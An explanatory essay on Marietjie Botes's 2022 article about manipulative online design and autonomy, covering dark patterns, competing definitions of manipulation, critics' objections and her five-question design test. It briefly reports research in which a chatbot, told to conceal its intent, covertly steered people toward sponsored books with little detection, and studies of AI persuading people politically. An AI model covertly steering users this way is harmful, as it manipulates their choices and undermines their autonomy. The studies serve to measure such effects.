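# Marietjie Botes on autonomy and manipulative online design

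## What is Botes writing about, and how does she separate manipulation from persuasion?

Marietjie Botes is a South African legal scholar who works on the law and ethics of new technologies. She spent 20 years as an attorney in health and biotechnology law before moving into research, and she now studies the governance of brain data at the University of Texas at Austin, according to *Marietjie Botes, PhD*, her profile page at Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics. In 2022, while she was affiliated with the University of Luxembourg and the University of KwaZulu-Natal, she published an article about how online platforms steer their users.

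Botes (2022), in *Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior*, argues that technologies that began as a way to personalise advertising now covertly and gradually move people toward goals that an algorithm has set in advance. People end up making choices that do not fit their own values and beliefs. In her view, this robs them of autonomy, meaning control over their own lives through choices that reflect those values and beliefs. She does not object to all influence. Some persuasive technologies are harmless, so her argument depends on distinguishing persuasion from manipulation.

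Botes wrote the article as a member of DECEPTICON ("Deceptive Patterns Online"), a project that ran from 2021 to 2024 with funding from the Luxembourg National Research Fund. LEADS, an EU training network for data scientists, also supported her. DECEPTICON studied deceptive designs, also known as dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users' decisions about money, data or time through manipulation, coercion or deception. The University of Luxembourg's *Deceptive Patterns Online (DECEPTICON) 2021-24* lists four goals: to measure how such designs affect behaviour, find ways to recognise them automatically, build tools for checking online services, and share the findings with regulators, designers and others. LIST, a partner institute, worded one of the aims differently in *DECEPTICON* (2021), saying the project would "functionally distinguish manipulation and deception" in online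 patterns, which is partly what Botes attempts in her article.

The research fund FNR explains the project in its *Spotlight on Young Researchers* with an everyday example of deceptive design, the cookie banner. When someone visits a website, a box asks for permission to track them. Accepting takes one click while refusing takes several, or the option for personalised advertising is already ticked and most people do not bother to untick it. Researchers on the project analysed 400 cookie banners and found that 30% used phrases such as "Accept the cookies to get the best user experience", even where the cookies were used for advertising.

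Deceptive Design's *Harms caused by deceptive patterns* collects several estimates of how common such designs are, and they vary considerably. A 2022 European study found at least one deceptive pattern on 97% of the websites and apps it covered, while a 2023 sweep by EU consumer authorities found them in 148 of 399 online shops (37%) and 27 of 102 apps. The researchers presumably counted different things. Even at 37%, a regular online shopper meets these designs often.

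### Persuasive technology, prediction products and the four forces

Botes builds on three bodies of older work. One is the study of persuasive technology, which BJ Fogg pioneered in the 1990s. Fogg's definition, as she quotes it, covers any computer hardware or software "intentionally designed to change a person's attitudes or behavior" in a way its makers chose beforehand. On his website, Fogg adds that the change must come through persuasion and social influence, not coercion. Neither wording requires the user to notice the attempt, and Botes accordingly treats persuasive technology in this technical sense as something that can be good or bad. She lists techniques from Fogg's work that designers built into algorithms, including tailoring, surveillance, conditioning and "tunneling" (leading the user through a fixed sequence of steps). To keep people engaged, she writes, social media companies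 added endless scrolling, photo tagging, the like button and the dots that show someone is typing a reply.

Botes draws on Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), to explain the commercial motive. In Zuboff's account, platforms gather more data about behaviour than they need to run their services. Software turns this surplus into what she calls prediction products, described in a text she wrote for Nesta as "calculations that anticipate what we will do now, soon, and later". The companies then sell these predictions to other businesses. Zuboff told The Intercept (2019) that companies have discovered they get the most predictive data by intervening in people's lives as they act, pushing them toward the outcome that a customer has paid for. This intervention affects autonomy because people lose what she calls the "right to the future tense", the ability to decide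 their own future.

Botes adopts that phrase and uses it throughout the article. She uses "prediction products" less strictly, sometimes to mean the surplus data itself. The difference matters somewhat because, on Zuboff's account, platforms sell likely outcomes, which they can do without handing over anyone's data. A rule that only stopped companies from sharing data would therefore leave the trade largely intact.

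The last piece of background comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, known for the slogan "code is law". Traditional laws regulate behaviour in the physical world, Lessig argued, while online the software and hardware do much of that work, and Botes draws the consequence that whoever controls the code controls the behaviour. Lessig named four forces that shape what people do. Botes applies them to social media as follows:

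- **Architecture:** the technology and design that determine how, when, why and how much people use a platform.
- **Market:** the business model, which determines what contact people have with advertisers, sellers and other third parties.
- **Norms:** shared ideas of what is acceptable, harmful or beneficial.
- **Law:** the rules that prohibit harmful practices and protect users' rights.

Botes argues that norms and law are missing from the online world, which leaves architecture and the market to shape behaviour. In her view, this threatens individual autonomy and eventually democracy.

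Botes does not quite mean "missing" literally, which would be too strong. She maintains that manipulative practices clash with the transparency and fairness that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, demands, and she grants in her conclusion that enough ethical principles already exist. She thinks they lack enforcement and an analysis detailed enough for engineers to apply, a gap she tries to fill with a test of five questions.

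Many other scholars share the underlying worry. McCann, O'Brolchain and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy*, searched five databases for work on the ethics of free, ad-funded platforms. They kept 86 of the 2,716 records they found. Forty of these 86 (47%) dealt with threats to autonomy, about twice as many as dealt with unfair market practices, the next largest group. Manipulation was the most common issue among the 40, appearing in 21 papers.

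These counts show what scholars worry about, not how often platforms manipulate anyone. McCann and colleagues included only papers that discuss ethical problems with the advertising model, so a high level of concern was built into the sample. Most of the papers also date from 2022 or earlier. The review still helps place Botes's article in the literature, though it does not appear in the review's reference list. Drawing on the papers they reviewed, McCann and colleagues define manipulation as influence through control of information in a way the person is unaware of, which is very close to Botes's definition.

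### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Botes acknowledges that many engineered techniques lie between persuasion and manipulation. She covers only four categories, and gives each a definition, an example and an ethical judgment.

**Persuasion** is an open attempt to change someone's mind that leaves them free to decide, and it is ethically acceptable. The person can recognize the technique, has time to think, and can compare the information with their own beliefs and commitments. Botes's example is an advertisement for "SatisFRIES", fries with less fat and fewer calories. The advertisement uses a logical argument to reduce the buyer's guilt. A very health-conscious person may still refuse the fries, someone prone to comfort eating may accept them, and Botes regards both choices as free.

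Coercion narrows a person's available or acceptable options and exploits their weaknesses to push them toward a set result. Botes borrows the philosopher Joel Rudinow's phrase "irresistible incentives" for what the coercer offers, meaning incentives that a person could overcome only through heroism, madness or something equally out of the ordinary. Her example is pop-up advertisements that target an individual's buying preferences and keep coming back until the website is so frustrating to navigate that the visitor is tempted to give in just to get rid of them. She calls coercion "definitely unethical".

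**Deception** means giving people false information or half-truths so that they decide as the deceiver wants, without knowing they have been deceived. Botes gives the example of a scam in which someone takes payment for a product that does not exist or a service they never intend to deliver. She calls deception clearly neither ethical nor legal, except for strictly monitored deception in some research studies, which she notes is controversial.

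**Manipulation** is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Botes draws mainly on Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define online manipulation as the use of information technology to "impose hidden influences on users" by targeting such weaknesses. For her, awareness is the biggest ethical difference between manipulation and persuasion. Her example is an advertisement that stresses a product's scarcity to rush a buyer who might otherwise have taken their time. Manipulation is unethical, she argues, because it keeps vital information from people and so "completely disrespects" their autonomy.

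### Where the categories blur

The scarcity example matters most because it is the only one Botes gives of manipulation, the article's subject, but it is also the hardest of the four to classify. If a shop announces that two items are left when it has two thousand, it is supplying false information to bring about a decision, which is deception by Botes's own definition. She seems to have such cases in mind, because she later lists "false scarcity" among manipulative techniques. If two items really are left, the announcement is true and useful to anyone who wants one. It may still hurry the buyer, but it looks much like persuasion.

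The vague claim "selling fast", with no figure attached, falls between these. Botes's reasoning fits this case best. The buyer cannot find out the true number of products, and Botes takes this to confirm that the influence is hidden. But the hidden thing is a fact about the stock. The attempt to influence is visible, and many shoppers will recognise it as a sales tactic. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum were describing influence that works outside a person's awareness, and a banner across the top of a product page is a doubtful example of that. Botes also concedes that the buyer can still consider their options on the basis of the product's specifications, "albeit under time pressure". If so, the scarcity claim has made the choice worse without taking it away, which is hard to reconcile with the verdict that manipulation disrespects autonomy completely.

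The pop-ups have the opposite problem, because they fall short of Rudinow's very high standard for coercion. Closing a browser tab doesn't take heroism. "Forced consent", where people must accept fixed legal terms or go without the service, is a better example of coercion because it does remove options. It was among the designs that Botes's project colleagues tested on users in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021). The targeted pop-up mainly wears people down, using a profile of their weaknesses that they have probably never seen, so it could just as well be classed as manipulation. Scams and scarcity claims work the same way on every visitor. The pop-up is the only one of Botes's four examples that depends on personal data, although she sets out to criticise data-driven influence.

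Even the acceptable category has unclear limits. Botes writes that the buyer of the fries has all the facts, but a person who knows only that they contain less fat does not know how much they still contain. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues count "loss-gain framing" as a deceptive design, and define it as selective disclosure that presents an action favorably while leaving out its risks. A strict reader could count the advertisement as an example, and might add that an appeal to the guilt of comfort eaters exploits a weakness.

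Some of this overlap is inherent in the subject. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues adopt a definition of dark patterns that lists "coercing, steering or deceiving" together, and they report that researchers agree one design can combine these strategies. A cookie banner, for example, can use misleading wording, hide the refusal button and wear the visitor down. Botes's four categories work better as a list of problems a design can have than as a way to sort designs into separate types.

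That may be enough for her purposes. She condemns coercion, deception and manipulation alike, so confusing one with another doesn't change her ethical verdict. It could matter to a lawyer, because a false stock figure is easier to prove than a hidden influence. A mistake about whether a design is persuasion is more serious, because it means condemning an acceptable practice or accepting an unethical one. Her colleagues found this distinction the hardest to make. Arianna Rossi and Lorena Sánchez Chamorro, both on the DECEPTICON project, told FNR that the line between legitimate persuasion and illegitimate manipulation is "thin". A pre-selected option can help someone who is overwhelmed by choice, but it can also lead them to give away their data. They said that the only difference in such cases is the goal, and that outsiders can only presume what a designer intended. Philippe Valoggia, who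 led the work at the partner institute, told LIST in an interview that a dark pattern is not manipulative for a site's visitors if they are well enough informed. If he is right, no one can classify a design without knowing who is using it.

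## Why does she hold that hidden influence threatens autonomy?

Botes condemns manipulation because it threatens autonomy. She starts from Immanuel Kant's view that human beings have a special moral status, later called dignity, so others must treat them as persons and never as mere resources. To test whether a company treats someone as an end, she asks whether that person has an interest in the company's goal or can share in it. People can share in a goal only if they have some control over whether to pursue it, so respecting persons means, in practice, respecting their choices.

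The passage she quotes suits her purpose because it comes from Kant's discussion of false promises. Someone who receives a false promise cannot agree to how the other person is using them, because they do not know about it.

Botes thinks respecting autonomy takes more than deferring to a choice, because people's values change with their circumstances and new information can make a choice that once seemed good look reckless. She concludes that respect must extend "over time and not only at a single point of contact". She does not say what this means for designers, but a site that treats one hurried click on "accept" as permanent permission would presumably fail to show such respect.

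The choices that deserve respect are those a person makes after considering complete and understandable information. Botes borrows a phrase for them from J.D. Hodson, who wrote on the ethics of legal coercion. Hodson held that each person should control their own life through their own "unencumbered choices". An encumbrance is anything that gets in the way of a proper decision. Some come from outside, such as deceptive designs, disguised advertisements and false claims of scarcity. Others come from inside, such as emotional stress or a mental vulnerability. Botes argues that the ethical problem arises when the two combine, and she lists three elements of what she calls a "perfect unethical storm":

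1. The person lacks adequate information to consider their options.
2. They lack full capacity to decide, because the influence reaches them when they may be at their most vulnerable.
3. Someone exerts undue influence on them through online manipulation that targets those same weaknesses.

An example in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, comes close to meeting all three. A psychiatrist's advertisement appears only to people the advertiser suspects have depression, and only at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. The technology to do this may already exist. The same paper recounts a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents describing an ability to detect when teenagers felt "defeated" or "overwhelmed". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

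The list is too narrow a definition for Botes's purposes, though. A pre-ticked box works on a calm visitor as well as a distressed one, and it requires no information about either. The box meets the first condition but arguably neither of the others. The list makes more sense as a description of the worst case.

It also leaves out hiddenness, which Botes brings in only afterwards. She then writes that the most alarming problem is that companies design many of these practices to work covertly, rather than that the practices exploit people's biases and weaknesses. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum had used nearly the same words about exploitation, calling the exploitation of biases and vulnerabilities "the most alarming problem confronting us today". Their view is closer to hers than this suggests, because they think that exploiting a bias is often how an influence stays hidden.

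### Habituation

Botes adds that the more accustomed people become to a platform, the less attention they pay to it, and that because users have no control over the platform, its owner is well placed to shape their habits. She infers that the platform's influence is mostly hidden and therefore potentially manipulative. Her argument closely follows Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who draw on the philosophical idea that people see through familiar devices to the task at hand. Someone reading the news on a phone attends to the news and hardly notices the phone or the layout of the app.

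The argument shifts between two meanings of "hidden", influence that somebody conceals and influence that a person has stopped paying attention to. The philosopher Michael Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists in an operation on you. You may not notice what the nurse does, but the nurse is not manipulating you. Klenk (2021) therefore argues in *(Online) manipulation* that going unnoticed is not sufficient for manipulation. Habituation explains how a manipulative design could escape notice for years, but Botes still has to show separately that the design is manipulative.

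### Can someone be manipulated and still be autonomous?

The main objection to Botes's argument predates it. In *Autonomy and Online Manipulation* (2019), Klenk and Hancock dispute the inference from manipulation to lost autonomy. They criticize Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, but Botes adopts the same definition of manipulation, so the objection applies to her argument too.

Klenk and Hancock grant that online technologies influence people, but they deny that calling an influence manipulative settles whether it takes away autonomy. A bachelor is unmarried by definition. Most bottles may be plastic, but nobody can work out from the word "bottle" that a particular one is. Klenk and Hancock argue that any link between manipulation and lost autonomy is of this second kind, so researchers need to check whether manipulative influences do take away autonomy.

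Klenk and Hancock support this with an imaginary app called Breakthrough. Its maker, Johannes, wants people to live free of social expectations. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where convention may have shaped them, and prompts users to reconsider. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends whose company now seems merely conventional and starts training for a triathlon. She understands and endorses her reasons, so she counts as autonomous on the two leading accounts they consider. Yet the app seems to have far too much power over her life, and Klenk and Hancock conclude that it manipulates her.

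This example is not very convincing. Cordula chose the app for its stated purpose and nothing in the story is hidden from her, so Botes could deny that she has been manipulated. Klenk's later definition, discussed below, also seems to imply that she has not been, because Johannes cares whether his users see their reasons.

Klenk and Hancock have a better argument that does not depend on the example. Whenever someone endorses an action on reflection, we can ask how they came to endorse it, whether those grounds were really their own, and so on without end. Manipulation could have entered at any stage, so if autonomy required a history entirely free of manipulation, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

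This is awkward for Botes, who also believes that manipulated information can gradually change what people value. If a news feed slowly shifts someone's values, their choices will fit their new values, so on a simple reading of her definition they are autonomous. To explain what has gone wrong, she needs a condition on how people acquire their values. She comes close to one when she objects to people's values changing without their awareness, but she does not develop it.

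In a brief reply to Klenk and Hancock, Botes agrees that manipulative techniques do not necessarily lead to a loss of autonomy. She says the two are connected by the hidden character of techniques that push people against their own values and beliefs. This explanation fits poorly with her concession. She has already defined manipulation as hidden influence, so hiddenness cannot distinguish manipulation that removes autonomy from manipulation that leaves it intact. The conflict with a person's values would have to make that distinction. But then a hidden influence that steered people toward their own goals would not harm autonomy, a result that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject. They hold that even well-meant manipulation does harm because it interferes with how a person decides, whatever the outcome, though they allow that a greater benefit can sometimes justify it.

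Klenk went further in 2021 and argued that manipulation need not be hidden. One of his cases, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, although nothing about his influence is secret. Klenk's online case is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, knows exactly why the advertisements are there and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

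Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would stop being manipulative the moment the buyer saw through him, although he had done nothing differently. On that view, victims might seem partly to blame for not noticing, and governments might prefer to educate the public, which is politically easier than regulating the companies.

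Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum partly answer this. They distinguish trying to manipulate someone from succeeding, and say that "attempted covertness" is what matters. A regulator can therefore object to the salesman's attempt even though it failed. This answer works less well for Zaire, since the advertisers were hardly trying to hide that they wanted to sell her something.

Klenk proposes defining manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have for doing so. The makers of a meditation app manipulate users if they send a reminder only to increase use of the app, but not if they send it because it helps users see why they might want to meditate. This definition fits much of what Botes criticises, including the visible pop-ups and typing dots, which are hard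 to count as manipulation if manipulation must be hidden.

However, Klenk admits that his definition would count a great many ordinary sales as manipulative. He accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself. Parents manipulate small children all the time, often rightly. Botes wants the word to imply an ethical judgment, but with Klenk's definition she would have to argue separately that each case of manipulation is wrong. Klenk also leaves open what it is to *be* manipulated, which is the question that concerns autonomy.

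Her reply to the objection holds only in a weaker form. Hiding an influence deprives people of a chance to resist it, which is a good reason to treat hidden influence as especially threatening. But people can lose autonomy in other ways too, as she accepts when she says that coercion, which is usually open, restricts their choices.

### Does noticing the influence help?

If a design harms autonomy because its influence is hidden, people should regain control once they notice that influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suggest something like this when they write that people who know about an influence factor that knowledge into their decisions. But they doubt that simply notifying people is enough, since people would need to know who is manipulating them, how and why.

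Botes's project colleagues had some evidence on this before her article came out. In July 2020, Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues showed 406 people in the UK ten redesigned screens, nine of which contained deceptive designs, for 10 to 40 seconds each. Participants described anything that might influence them. They then read an explanation of each design and rated how likely it was to sway them on a scale from −2 to 2.

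People who spotted more designs considered themselves slightly less likely to be influenced, which supports Botes. General awareness that websites can influence people made no such difference on average. The results for single designs fit her view less well. The screen with a scarcity message, her own example of manipulation, was the easiest to recognise, with 84% identifying the design correctly. Yet it received the second-highest influence rating of the nine (0.39), after a video service that automatically plays the next episode (0.72). The study takes its title from a participant who felt manipulated by video streaming and booking sites despite being aware of it.

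These were people's guesses about themselves, and a survey like this is poorly suited to detecting influence that people do not notice. An experiment that recorded what people did gives Botes more support. In *SusBench* (2026, first released in October 2025), Guo, Wolfe and colleagues inserted deceptive designs into 55 real websites and asked 29 people to carry out ordinary shopping tasks. Only four suspected that the researchers had planted the designs. The team gave similar tasks to five AI agents (programs that operate a web browser for a user) built on models from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the share of cases in which people and agents avoided each design.

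| Design | People | AI agents (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.3–14.7% |
| Preselected option | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% |
| Trick wording | 46.7% | 34.1–52.3% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60.0% | 45.2–83.9% |
| Shaming those who refuse | 85.3% | 82.9–97.1% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 65.5–100% |
| Fake popularity or reviews | 90.9% | 92.6–93.9% |
| Forced action | 91.7% | 82.9–91.7% |
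| Making one button more prominent | 100% | 95.2–100% |

Designs that hid something worked best on both people and agents, while most designs that applied pressure openly failed. Guo and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus on the covert designs.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted failures, though. In the hidden-information tasks, an extra fee appeared only if shoppers clicked on a line of text, and anyone who never clicked counted as having fallen for the design. Shoppers also failed if they left a preselected option unchanged, whereas they could avoid most of the open designs just by declining an offer. Trick wording is a cleaner comparison because shoppers had to choose between two buttons, and they still chose wrongly more than half the time. The participants were also young and well educated, with a median age of 25, and they were shopping in a university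 room.

The agents' results complicate the psychological side of Botes's account. Agents do not get tired or feel guilty, yet they failed on much the same designs. This suggests that a page can mislead by leaving out or garbling what a reader needs, without exploiting any emotional weakness. That fits her first condition, inadequate information, better than the other two.

In the same study, habituation made some participants more wary and others less attentive. Some said that years online had taught them to close anything that pops up or to watch for preselected boxes. Others said they dismissed messages by reflex without reading them, which is what trick wording relies on.

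Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested disclosure directly in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Across two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4% of people picked a sponsored book, close to the rate expected by chance, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted those books. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected the steering. But an explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect on people's choices.

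People can learn from a label that someone paid for a recommendation, but not how the conversation is steering them, so Botes could say that the important part stayed hidden. Even so, the result counts against treating concealment as the main source of an influence's power. Concealment makes manipulation hard to detect, but people may still follow an influence they have been told about.

### From individuals to democracy

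Botes extends the argument from individuals to society by drawing on the philosopher Suzy Killmister, who divides autonomy into four dimensions that together make up self-governance: self-definition, self-realisation, self-unification and self-constitution. Botes argues that people can govern themselves collectively only if they can do so individually. If technology covertly and persistently changes what people believe and value, it will change how they evaluate options and act, and eventually what they decide together. She does not say which of the four dimensions a deceptive design damages.

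This combines two claims that need different support. The first concerns legitimacy. Elections deserve respect because they record choices that voters made for themselves, so manipulating voters is wrong even if it doesn't change who wins. The second claim is that manipulation changes what democracies decide.

Botes illustrates the danger with Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm at the centre of a 2018 scandal. She reports that it collected the data of about 87 million Facebook users to build detailed profiles, intending to tailor advertisements to their psychology and influence their votes in the 2016 US presidential election. That figure counts people whose data the firm obtained, not those who saw a tailored advertisement or changed their vote. Botes nevertheless writes that the profiling undermined people's autonomy, as if the attempt had worked. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum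 are more careful and say only that the firm "claimed" to build advertisements around voters' personality traits. The case supports the complaint about legitimacy but doesn't show what effect the profiling had.

Newer experiments show that political messages can change views substantially, at least in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved people by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. Of those who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

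The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Personal targeting looks less important. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three ways of tailoring messages to people's existing attitudes and, in some cases, their demographic and political details. The gains were small compared with those from larger models and further training. None of these methods targeted people in a moment of emotional weakness, which Botes fears most, so this evidence leaves that worry largely untested.

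A change of opinion also may not change how someone votes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that short AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The participants were also paid to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort.

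These findings make Botes's concern about results more plausible than Cambridge Analytica does, but they point to a somewhat different danger. An AI system that wins people over with many relevant facts is close to what she calls persuasion, provided the facts are true and people know what the system is trying to do. Her argument about hidden influence gives her little reason to object to such a system, even if the owner of the best one can sway far more voters than anyone else.

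## What safeguards did she propose, and would they work?

Botes ends her 2022 article with five questions to help scientists decide, while designing a technology, whether it is persuasive and acceptable or manipulative and unethical. Slightly shortened, the questions that Botes proposes are:

1. **Intention disclosure:** Is the algorithm's aim clear to the user, or is the user consciously aware of the influence it may have on them?
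2. **Option consideration:** Can the user actively think about their options in light of their values, beliefs, desires and commitments?
3. **Exploitation:** Does the algorithm exploit a psychological, emotional or behavioural weakness for a purpose that may not fit the user's values and beliefs?
4. **Resource versus person:** Does the algorithm use the person as a resource for reaching a predetermined goal, or does it respect their autonomy and let them determine the outcome?
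5. **Control:** Does the user keep control over their decision-making, and can they decide freely?

Oddly, no question on the list covers whether the information people receive is true or complete, although Botes had made complete and understandable information a condition for a choice that deserves respect. A shop that invents a low stock figure would have to fail the test on other grounds, probably because its customers cannot weigh their options properly. The test also has only two results, persuasive or manipulative, while Botes distinguishes four kinds of influence. An openly coercive design would fail the control question and so count as manipulative, even though she defines manipulation as hidden.

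### The test applied to a video feed

An app with an endless feed of short videos can serve as an illustration, though the example is not Botes's. An algorithm picks each video to maximise viewing time, and the next one starts automatically. Advertising funds the app, and its users know this. One user opens it at eleven at night, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and stops at half past twelve.

This viewer knows that the company wants people to keep watching, which may be enough for intention disclosure. They probably don't know what the algorithm has learned about them, and at twenty to twelve they aren't thinking about its influence. Botes joined the two halves of the question with "or", so either kind of knowledge seems to be enough for the feed to pass, though it would fail if she had used "and".

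The viewer can stop to consider their options at any time, but the feed has no natural pause for doing so. The algorithm exploits a weakness when it keeps a tired person watching because they are reluctant to stop, but someone who has set the evening aside for videos is getting what they wanted.

The resource question has no single answer, because the company both earns money from people's attention and lets them choose when to leave, as any newspaper with advertisements does. Kant objected to using people *merely* as a means, and Botes's either/or wording leaves out that qualification. Finally, the viewer formally keeps control, since they can close the app with one tap, but the dispute is over whether a person who meant to stop an hour ago is deciding freely.

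For the late-night viewer, disclosure and control count in the feed's favour and exploitation counts against it. Botes doesn't explain how to combine such answers. If one bad answer is enough, most media that depend on advertising could fail on the resource question. If most answers decide, an app could exploit depressed teenagers and still pass. Treating exploitation as decisive would avoid both results, but the other four questions would then matter much less. She also sets no threshold for how many users a design must affect, or how badly, before it counts as manipulative.

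She also doesn't make anyone responsible for applying the test. The scientists she has in mind know what the algorithm maximises, but they may work for the company that profits from it. Users can't inspect the algorithm, though they know whether they meant to keep watching. A regulator would be more impartial but would need the company's data. The questions work better as prompts in a design review, where nobody needs a final verdict. For example, a team that added a stopping point after twenty minutes would improve its answers to the questions about option consideration and control.

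### Whose intention?

The definition of manipulation that Botes borrows requires the hiding to be intentional. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that in many cases of algorithmic curation, nobody can identify the manipulative intention that such accounts require.

Graff, a philosopher at Utrecht University, imagines a woman called Alice who opens a social network one evening and sees photo after photo of her friends at parties. She becomes dissatisfied with staying at home. Then an advertisement for a ticket seller appears, and she buys two tickets to see a band she only vaguely likes. The algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening. In a second version, the photos have the same effect, but a friend who knows nothing about her mood suggests the concert. Her decision is no better reasoned,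 yet we would not accuse the friend of manipulating her. This is why it seems natural to say that manipulation requires an intention.

It is hard to say whose intention that would be on the social network. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and companies control their public statements too carefully for these to be good evidence of what they intend. It may be that no individual employee foresaw the harm, even if the company as a whole could have. Graff thinks critics of the platforms should not base their argument on the algorithm having intentions, because the idea that software can have them is so controversial.

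He therefore proposes an account that does not depend on the influencer's intentions. Online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He compares this to negligence. A housing company whose building collapses on its tenants is in the wrong whatever it intended, and someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them even if they never develop cancer.

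Graff argues that autonomy requires people to be able to act for good reasons and to make decisions that fit their longer-term plans and commitments. Alice had planned to spend some of her evenings learning French. One concert hardly matters, but if the network reaches her when she feels insecure evening after evening, she may never learn French, and may eventually doubt that she is someone who cares about languages.

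The example also shows a limit to disclosure. A Facebook feature tells people why they are seeing a particular advertisement. Graff imagines Alice reading and agreeing with a similar notice, which says her activity suggests an interest in more active evenings. She now has a reason to go out, but the notice hasn't helped her with her French.

Botes can keep her disclosure question if she asks about an algorithm's target instead of its intention. Engineers train a feed's algorithm toward a target, such as watch time, and a company can publish that target without anyone having to decide whether software has intentions. Her wording allows this, since it mentions an "end goal" as well as an intention. The other part of her question, whether users are aware of the influence, does not depend on intention.

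The resource question needs more revision. Only someone with goals can use a person as a resource, so it makes more sense to ask the question about the company than about the algorithm. Even then, a company can want people to keep watching without wanting to bypass their judgment. On Graff's account, it is better to ask whether the company can predict that its feed will make people less able to live by their own commitments, and whether it could change the feed. The company in the illustration could look for evidence in its own records, for instance by counting how often people override time limits they set for themselves.

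Graff thereby makes the company answerable, which Botes's test does not, but he doesn't set a threshold either. He objects to influence that is likely to leave people "substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be". That depends on what they would otherwise be doing, and many of them might be watching television. He thinks algorithms are worse than everyday distractions because they target individual weaknesses, but he offers his examples as illustrations, not comprehensive evidence. He also grants that findings on social media and self-esteem are somewhat inconclusive.

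### Guidelines with little force

Botes draws on three earlier attempts to set standards, none of which would give a user grounds to sue a platform. In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Botes reports that the group wanted AI systems to treat people as moral subjects, not as objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated", and to protect their mental integrity as well as their bodies.

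Two months earlier, the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had adopted a declaration on the "manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes". The ministers saw a risk to people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. They urged member states to hold public debates about where acceptable persuasion ends, and did not claim to know exactly where themselves.

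The third is the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Botes attributes two principles to it: that designers should consider whether the intended outcome or the motive would be unethical if no technology were involved, and that creators must take responsibility for all reasonably predictable outcomes of the technology's use.

The expert group's guidelines are voluntary. The declaration is a political statement that creates no legal duties for governments or platforms. The ACM's code applies to its members, whom the association can discipline, but not to the companies that employ them.

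The principle about predictable outcomes is the most useful part of this material because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. It is close to Graff's account, published three years after Botes's article. Botes cites the principle but does not include it in her five questions.

### Autonomy as a human right

In her introduction, Botes promises more than an ethical test, saying the article will explore how autonomy "should be protected as a formal human right". But her conclusion doesn't draft such a right, name a court that could hear complaints, or propose a remedy for someone whose autonomy a platform has damaged. She agrees with the philosopher Luciano Floridi that ethics goes beyond formal compliance with existing laws. That is a good reason to supplement the law with ethics, but it doesn't explain why the promised right is missing.

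Writing such a right into law would take considerable work. Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues (2023), in *Minding rights*, point out that legal rights are more than moral claims in legal form. They are technical, depend on the other rights and rules around them, and are often so general that courts must work out what they mean in a particular case. In many countries, an international right has no effect in court until parliament passes a law. A right against platforms would also require governments to impose matching duties on companies, because human rights mainly bind states.

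A right to mental integrity, which protects people against interference with their minds, comes close to what Botes wants, but it shares her main difficulty. People constantly influence one another's beliefs and feelings, so Ligthart and colleagues want the right to leave room for honest persuasion by argument. They ask whether an interference must be harmful, or at least have significant effects, to violate the right. Botes's distinction between persuasion and manipulation could help a court apply the right, but judges would still have to set the threshold for a violation.

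### Consent and new rights for brain data

Botes has returned to rights and consent in her work on brain technology, where the proposals are more concrete. She wrote two papers in this area with the same four co-authors. All five wrote parts of the earlier paper and Botes prepared the final draft, so its proposals belong to the group.

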